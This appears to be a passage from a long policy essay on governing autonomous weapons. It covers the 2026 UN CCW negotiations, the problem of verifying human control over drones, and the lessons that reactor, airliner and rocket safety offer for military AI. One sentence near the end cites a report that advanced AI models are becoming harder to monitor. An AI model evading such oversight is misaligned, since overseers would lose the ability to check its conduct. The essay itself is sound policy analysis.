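| Landmines | High on a long land border | Partly | Clear | Weak, because Russia never joined |
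| New START | High, but both sides kept large arsenals | Yes | Clear, because it is a number | Strong |
| Incidents at Sea | Low | Yes, both crews are there | Partly a matter of judgement | Strong and immediate |
| Autonomous weapons | High, and probably rising | Hardly | Disputed | Strong between equals, weak against rebels |

Fear of reprisal may deserve more weight than it usually gets in explaining why states refrain from using a weapon. Nazi Germany had nerve agents but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because its leaders expected the Allies to reply in kind. Syrian forces used gas on people who had none to use in return. A government that might turn autonomous weapons on its own population would also face victims unable to reply in kind, and other states' restraint gives it little reason to hold back.

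Inspection matters most when a state would gain by cheating. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, and New START lapsed despite having some of the best ever devised. But governments most readily ban weapons they don't want, so a ban that everyone obeys may have changed very little. The laser ban is therefore weak evidence that states could also give up a weapon they think they need.

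### Thirteen years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons. They set up a formal expert group in 2016, endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, and failed in 2021 to agree on negotiations. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats could therefore work on a text without settling whether it would become law. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

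That month, 128 countries agreed on the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian diplomats had first removed several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics, according to a fuller summary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The summary describes a closed meeting on the last day, where the two countries each had about ten lawyers and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

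Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, so American negotiators had opposed international rules similar to ones their government already imposed on itself. They may have wanted to stay free to change the directive, which was under review, or simply disliked answering to other states for it.

The main legal dispute is whether existing law is enough. Russia says existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms, Jurist reported. The United States also largely wants each state to set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. Israel and India also oppose negotiations. Most governments reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.

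Russia is right that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, but that law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search by itself or whether a person must be able to call it back. A state that already meets a high standard would lose little by writing it down, so a state that objects presumably wants to keep some options that the text would forbid.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

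The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty saw the seventh, in Geneva from 16 November, as their best chance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a set of binding rules attached to the CCW, which has five. On 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate.

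Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered the opponents a slower timetable. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Six days after he released it, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in New York. A majority can pass a resolution there, but it is not binding.

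At the AI weapons treaty talks in Geneva, all 128 parties had to agree. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, and its procedural objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

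By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. That would be about three-quarters of the CCW's membership. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents. But being open to negotiating a treaty is a much weaker commitment than being ready to sign one.

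*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies reported the same result.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
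| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has drafted it.

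The Swiss government welcomed the deal as a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry accepted that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, but pointed out that the consensus rule had made one impossible for now, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the deal a significant achievement, but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

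The Red Cross regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Campaigners were harsher in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), where Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said it put the problem off for two more years. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

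The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The mandate the majority wanted would have left the veto in place, because the CCW also adopts protocols by consensus. Russia or the United States could have let the talks run until 2028 and then rejected the result. A commitment to negotiate a protocol would have made that refusal more embarrassing and given the drafters a clearer task. Losing it is a setback, but the experts can still write a complete set of rules that other states could later adopt outside the CCW.

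States may have to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A protocol adopted in 2003 deals only with explosives left behind after a war. Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework, as Canada and its partners did with landmines.

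### Why human control is hard to inspect

If every major power accepted a rule that a person must approve each attack on a human target, each government would want to know whether its rivals were obeying it. New START's inspectors counted warheads, which are difficult to make and slow to move. But changing one setting can be enough to make a drone attack without waiting for approval. An inspector who examined Anduril's Altius, for example, could not tell from the hardware whether an operator chooses its targets.

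Suppose a country owns 1,000 drones and secretly lets 50 of them attack without approval. If inspectors could recognise the forbidden software and examined 60 drones at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.95^60). But if technicians can load the permitted version onto all 50 overnight, inspectors who give a day's notice will find nothing, and the technicians can reinstall the forbidden version afterwards.

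Letting inspectors read the software would not solve this. A defence ministry is unlikely to show its targeting code to a rival who could use it to fool the weapon. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the drones were running the code they had read, and would still be running it during a war.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who both favour a ban, proposed that armies record what the weapon detected and what its operator ordered in each strike. The army would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a hash of it, a short string of characters that would come out different if anybody altered the record. If a strike later looked suspicious, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

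A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the hash was lodged. The record could still have been false from the start, or the officer who pressed "approve" might not have looked at the picture. An army could also refuse to hand the record over, although the other parties could draw conclusions from its refusal. Logs would be most useful if they also showed how long each officer had a file open.

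Inspectors could learn more by watching how a unit works. If 400 drones attack within ten minutes and eight people operate them, each operator has 50 drones and 12 seconds for each one. Inspectors could then doubt that the operators are judging every strike, without reading any code. Observers at an exercise could also ask the hosts to jam the radio link and see whether the drones stop attacking. An army could behave well during the exercise and fight differently in war, but it would then have to train its crews in two ways, and any crew member might reveal this.

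Verification has relied heavily on insiders who reveal violations. The West learned about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ weapons programme, from scientists who had worked there. A programme like that needs thousands of people, but a few programmers might be enough to remove human approval from a fleet of drones. Automation can therefore reduce the number of witnesses as well as the number of people who might refuse orders. Legal protection for engineers who report violations would partly make up for this, though few engineers in a dictatorship would trust it.

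States would more easily agree to give notice of tests. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and each could check the notices against its own sensors. Similar notices before large tests of drone swarms would make a neighbour less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though they would not show who controlled the drones. Avoiding that mistake matters more if the neighbour's defences also react automatically.

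How much verification is enough depends on what a state could gain by cheating. If a few hundred unsupervised drones would make little difference to a war, states could live with imperfect checks, as they do with blinding lasers. If jamming made supervised drones useless and gave the side with unsupervised ones a decisive advantage, even a small chance of undetected cheating might be too much. The war in Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily, suggests that this advantage is growing. States would gain less by cheating if the rule let drones finish an attack within a small area that a person had just checked, instead of requiring a live link throughout.

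### Voluntary norms or binding rules

The American alternative to a treaty is a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The State Department launched it in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. Those governments are expected to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, has produced similar statements.

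Governments can agree on voluntary norms within months, revise them as the technology changes, and apply them to decision-support software, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out. Armies that would never let a rival inspect their weapons may still be willing to compare testing methods. Such norms also need little verification, because testing drones properly helps an army avoid attacks on its own troops by its own weapons, whether or not its enemy does the same.

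That last argument applies to mistakes but not to wrongful orders. A government that wants its weapons to hit their targets reliably has its own reasons to follow a norm on testing, but one that wants to starve a town has no such reason to follow a norm against it. Because the declaration is not binding, other states cannot hold that government to it. The declaration also leaves each army to judge its own conduct.

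Support for voluntary norms can fade too. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the statement at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the statement issued there, and the United States and China both declined. That result is evidence against a common argument for voluntary norms, that they can bring in the great powers when treaties can't.

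A treaty can change how the states that join it behave, because their parliaments pass laws, their armies rewrite their manuals and their companies stop making the weapon. It may also affect states that stay out. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but it used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the two decades after 1997. In 2024, however, it agreed to supply some to Ukraine. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope for a similar effect.

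If 98 states signed a treaty without Russia, the signatories nearest to it, such as Poland and the Baltic states, would face an army free to use drones that select their own targets. They could insist on exceptions for defence, keep the treaty at some risk to themselves, or leave it after a few years. A treaty that banned only weapons that target people, and allowed those that attack tanks and launchers, would restrict them less and might last longer. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for such a ban, as the Red Cross did earlier. It would still be hard to tell from the outside whether a drone that recognises tanks could also recognise people.

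States can adopt both voluntary norms and a treaty, and rivals who reject both might still accept something like the Incidents at Sea agreement. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version for autonomous systems in 2021. Naval officers could agree, for example, that uncrewed vessels will signal when nobody is controlling them and will keep a fixed distance from foreign warships. Each side could see whether the other was following such rules, though the rules would not protect civilians in a town under attack.

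## Civil safety engineering, and which earlier safeguards fit AI

Governments send their own inspectors into nuclear power stations, aircraft factories and rocket launch sites, though they would never let a rival inspect their drones. Engineers at these sites have spent decades controlling machines that can kill many people and have no judgement. Their methods mostly guard against error rather than deliberate misuse, because the owners of these machines seldom intend harm.

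### Barriers and automatic shutdown

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if cooling fails. *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes three barriers that contain the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes hold the uranium pellets, a steel vessel 9 to 12 inches thick surrounds the tubes, and a concrete and steel building surrounds the vessel. Several cooling systems back one another up, and diesel generators provide electricity if the plant loses its normal supply.

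Engineers call this defence in depth. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces the idea to the trenches of the First World War. The NRC says the purpose is to compensate for uncertainty, including uncertainty about new technology with little operating history. In the 1950s engineers could not calculate how likely a reactor accident was, so they added barriers that would help whatever the cause.

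A reactor also has a trip system, which shuts it down if measurements such as temperature or pressure pass a set limit. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1997), this system has to be separate from the equipment that runs the plant, and it has to fail into a safe state, so that a power cut or a disconnected cable stops the reactor. For each type of accident, it should be able to respond to at least two different measurements, in case one is wrong. If the system uses computers, designers also have to analyse whether one software fault could disable several safeguards at once. A federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires one common type of reactor to have additional equipment of a different design that starts an emergency water supply if the trip system fails.

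An army could build something similar into a loitering munition. A simple circuit with its own clock and position sensor could disarm the warhead after ten minutes, or when the munition left its search area, whatever the targeting software had computed. The safe state is harder to identify for other weapons. Disarming the munition protects the people below it, but switching off a ship's defences while eight missiles are approaching would endanger the crew.

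Layers can also fail together. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An air-cooled generator kept working because it differed from the flooded ones in design and stood on higher ground, and operators used it to save two other reactors.

### How safe a reactor has to be

In 1986 the NRC decided how much risk a reactor may add for people living nearby. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death they already face from other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.

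Nobody can measure risks that small directly, so the staff use simpler targets. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and if it does, the containment building should have at most a one-in-ten chance of failing. The commission also wanted large releases of radioactivity to happen less than once in a million years of operation, but its staff could not find a practical definition of "large release" and gave up in 1993.

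To check a design against such targets, engineers list the events that could start an accident, then estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. This method can underestimate the risk. Power reactors around the world have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about once in 4,000 years of operation, or two and a half times as often as the American target allows. The comparison is unfair to American reactors, since only one of the five was American. But the three at Fukushima failed because of a single tsunami, and an analyst who treated each reactor separately would have missed the risk of one wave disabling them all.

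The commission left sabotage out of a 1983 trial version of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Wrongful orders pose the same problem, because an engineer cannot estimate how often a commander will decide to starve a town in the way one estimates how often a valve sticks.

### A regulator independent of the operator

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. These protections were meant to let them refuse a licence that the industry and the White House both wanted.

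Japan had a weaker regulator. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a meeting of former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that engineers at the company that owned the Fukushima plant had known a 16-metre tsunami was possible, but the regulator took no action.

The NRC has lost much of its independence. President Trump fired one of its commissioners in 2025, and the White House began reviewing all its draft rules, as Camacho reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about another agency, that presidents may dismiss such commissioners at will. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless courts, insurers, Congress and the industry do more to prevent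 them.

In July the commission proposed to drop its rule that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The maximum doses would stay the same. The commission's chairman said the change would only remove ambiguity, while a critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that some permissible doses could rise. The change may well be reasonable, but the president had ordered the agency to revise its radiation limits, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the evidence persuaded the commissioners or they feared for their jobs.

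Military AI in the United States has never had a regulator like the old NRC. The officials who review autonomous weapons all serve under the president.

### Airliners and the 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have to meet a much stricter target than reactor designers. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from the aim that failures of aircraft systems should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also tells designers to assume that more failures will follow the first, unless the combination is extremely improbable.

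The FAA has to certify each new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Once an aircraft is in service, pilots, mechanics and controllers can report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The system works partly because the agency that collects the reports cannot take away a pilot's licence.

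Certification failed to catch a dangerous flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, yet it had left MCAS out of their manual.

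The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Delegating made some sense, because the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

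Boeing eventually changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. If each sensor goes badly wrong once in 100,000 flight hours, one sensor alone misses the billion-hour target by a factor of 10,000. Two independent sensors would both go wrong in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

The Pentagon could become as dependent on AI companies as the FAA was on Boeing. Its lawyers have told a court that it can't evaluate large AI models the way it evaluates physical equipment. If so, it has to trust the maker's tests or hire people who can run independent ones.

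### Rockets and the officer who could destroy them

For decades, an officer at each American launch site watched a rocket's track and could blow the rocket up by radio if it headed towards a town. In February 2017 an automatic system took over that job for a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch from Florida, and such systems have since become standard. Before launch, staff load the limits of the permitted flight path onto the rocket's computers, which compare the rocket's position and speed with those limits and destroy it if it crosses one.

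The automatic system reacts faster than the officer did. A rocket travelling at two kilometres a second covers six kilometres in the three seconds a person might need to react. The system also works if the radio link fails. It applies a simple rule with limits that people choose calmly beforehand, and engineers can test it against thousands of simulated failures. A mistaken decision usually destroys an expensive rocket over the sea and kills nobody.

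In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship began to tumble on its first full test flight. Its automatic destruct system fired the explosive charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The computer had correctly applied its rule for when to destroy the rocket, but the charges were too weak. Engineers could find that fault, repair it and test the repair.

Much the same reasoning supports an automatic limit on how long and how far a loitering munition may search. It doesn't support letting the munition decide whether to attack a launcher parked beside a bakery, because no simple rule settles that question and a mistake would kill the people queuing there.

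Rocket safety also offers some protection against a wrongful order. A launch company cannot widen the limits to save its rocket, because public safety authorities have to approve those limits. If another headquarters set a munition's boundaries and excluded the whole town from them, the commander could not use that munition to destroy the bakery. She could still use another weapon, or persuade that headquarters to redraw the boundaries.

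### A maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose applying the reactor regulators' method to nuclear command. Nuclear-armed states would agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and design their systems to stay below it. American engineers already have numerical limits for accidental detonation, but those limits cover fires and crashes involving a bomb, not false warnings to a president.

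Saltini and Pan think governments should promise a result instead of a particular safeguard. They borrow the NRC's example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the designer uses a ripcord or an automatic device. In their view, a promise to keep a human in the loop is like a promise to fit a ripcord, because it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is.

They suggest tracing how a false threat report from an AI system could lead to war. The table does this with invented numbers. In the second column, the officers check the report against the original sensor data. In the third, they mostly rely on a summary written by the same AI.

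| Step | Officers check the sensor data | Officers rely on the AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that isn't happening | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| **Accidental launch** | **1 in 10 million a year** | **1 in 200,000 a year** |

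Both cases have humans in the loop, yet the risk is 50 times higher in the second. This supports Saltini and Pan's complaint that the promise of human control is too vague.

The numbers are hard to check because no country can run its warning system for 10 million years. Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates may prove impossible, or that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high, but they think the attempt would still expose the weakness of present promises, and they are probably right. The limit seems less promising as the basis for an agreement between rivals, because each government would calculate its own risk from secret data and could easily choose flattering assumptions. The limit also covers only accidents, so a leader who deliberately ordered an unprovoked nuclear attack would not breach it.

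### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers are loosening the standards that nuclear engineers established. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1.

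AI companies' safety policies rarely contain numbers like these. Khlaaf and West cite promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which specify neither a probability nor what counts as a catastrophe. They argue that companies set their own limits and use fear of China to justify lax ones.

They also object to testing AI on general tasks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft against requirements for its intended use, so they would not accept an engine's good performance in a speedboat as grounds for approving an airliner. Similarly, a model that solves puzzles may be poor at recognising launchers. Engineers grade safety equipment on a four-level scale. The lowest level allows it to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows no more than 0.01%. As a rough comparison, a target list with one wrong name in ten would barely reach the lowest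 level.

The paper appeared in April 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of the doubts in it about what models can do are out of date. Its argument about who should set the limits does not depend on those doubts. Directive 3000.09, for example, sets no number for the "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks and no public procedure for choosing one.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they argue that human performance is the wrong standard for AI because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. People chose targets before software did, so if an army made the same number of strikes either way, rejecting software that made half as many mistakes would lead to more deaths. An army could require the software both to do better than the analysts it replaces and to keep its error rate below a fixed limit.

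Developers reply that delay is dangerous too, because a rival may get better weapons first. Khlaaf and West answer that unreliable AI weakens the army that adopts it. They are probably right about errors that make an army shoot at its own troops. However, an army suffers much less when its software mistakes a foreign civilian van for a launcher, so it has less self-interest in preventing errors that harm civilians.

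### Earlier safeguards and their AI counterparts

Most safeguards developed for nuclear weapons and civil technology have a counterpart for AI, but each counterpart lacks something that made the original effective.

| Earlier safeguard | AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of nuclear material | An outside body holds the model on its own servers | A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
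| Coded lock on a nuclear weapon | Encryption, or a code needed to run the software | A decrypted copy runs without the code |
| Two-person rule | A second officer or a second model | Both may make the same mistake |
| Separate satellite and radar warnings | Original reports shown beside the AI's summary | Nothing requires anybody to read them |
| Barriers around a reactor | Isolated computers and restricted networks | A wrong setting can connect the AI to the outside |
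| Automatic reactor shutdown | A separate circuit that disarms the weapon | Switching off is not always safe in battle |
| Failure target per flight hour | A maximum rate of wrongful attacks | Nobody can list all the ways the software may fail |
| Aircraft certification | Tests before use and after each update | Updates may arrive faster than testers can work |
| Confidential incident reports | A shared record of errors and near misses | Secrecy, and no neutral body to collect the reports |
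| Independent regulator | Outside inspectors with security clearances | Authority to stop a military programme |
| Automatic destruction of stray rockets | Fixed limits on time and area | Little, if someone else sets the limits |
| Treaty inspections | Tamper-evident records of attacks | An instrument that can recognise forbidden software |

Several safeguards in the table fit AI poorly because software can be copied. A stolen warhead is missing from its bunker, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Many nuclear safeguards therefore suit the drone, its warhead and its radio link better than the software. Protecting that hardware still helps, because a thief who copies a targeting program also needs a weapon to use it with.

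The last row reflects a related problem: nobody has a detector that can establish what an AI model will do. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

Updates matter because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose testing takes four months and the developer releases a new version every three. The army must then use software that nobody has fully tested, or fall further behind with each release. The army has some choice about this, because a model doesn't change by itself once the army has its own copy. Airlines, similarly, do not let manufacturers alter flight controls every few weeks. But an army that kept the same version for years would also keep its known faults, and the enemy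 would have longer to learn how to fool it.

Engineers assessing a reactor can start from a list of pipes, pumps and valves that might break. They sometimes miss a sequence of failures, but they know what each part is for. A neural network, the kind of software behind modern image recognition and language models, learns its behaviour from examples. Its engineers can't work out what would happen if each of its millions or billions of internal numbers were wrong. They may discover that it confuses cranes with launchers at sunset only after it has done so. That is a reason to rely less on a calculated failure rate and more on barriers that work whatever the software does, as reactor designers did in the 1950s.

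Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two people. If a model misses one error in 100 and its copy misses 90% of those same errors, about one error in 111 gets through both. With an independent second checker that had the same miss rate, only one in 10,000 would. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than expected, because they may have learned from much of the same data.

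Separately written software has long had this problem. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers made similar mistakes on the hard parts.

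### What software makes easier

Some of these differences favour AI. An army that finds a fault in one drone can correct or ground 10,000 identical drones within hours. By contrast, American regulators kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months, and some faults in nuclear weapons went uncorrected for more than a decade after engineers reported them.

AI is also easier to test. Engineers could never run the three million tests needed to show that a warhead's failure rate is one in a million, but if a simulated test of an AI system takes one second, 1,000 computers can run that many in 50 minutes. The results are much weaker evidence if the simulated streets don't resemble real ones, or if most of the test cases are nearly the same.

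Software can also record every image it received, every label it produced and every button an officer pressed. Investigators of a drone strike could have the whole exchange to the millisecond, whereas historians still argue about who said what aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. A complete log may still not reveal why a model produced a label or recommendation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

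An army can also send a new limit to all its drones at once, for example by forbidding attacks within 500 metres of a school that has just taken in refugees. But whoever can send that limit can usually remove it just as quickly. If one commander controls the updates, she can allow attacks on a whole town with a single message. An army could prevent this by letting any authorised officer tighten a limit immediately but requiring a second officer, outside the first one's chain of command, to approve any loosening. The circuit that enforces the limit would have to check both approvals itself, because if software did the checking, a commander who could rewrite that software could remove the check.
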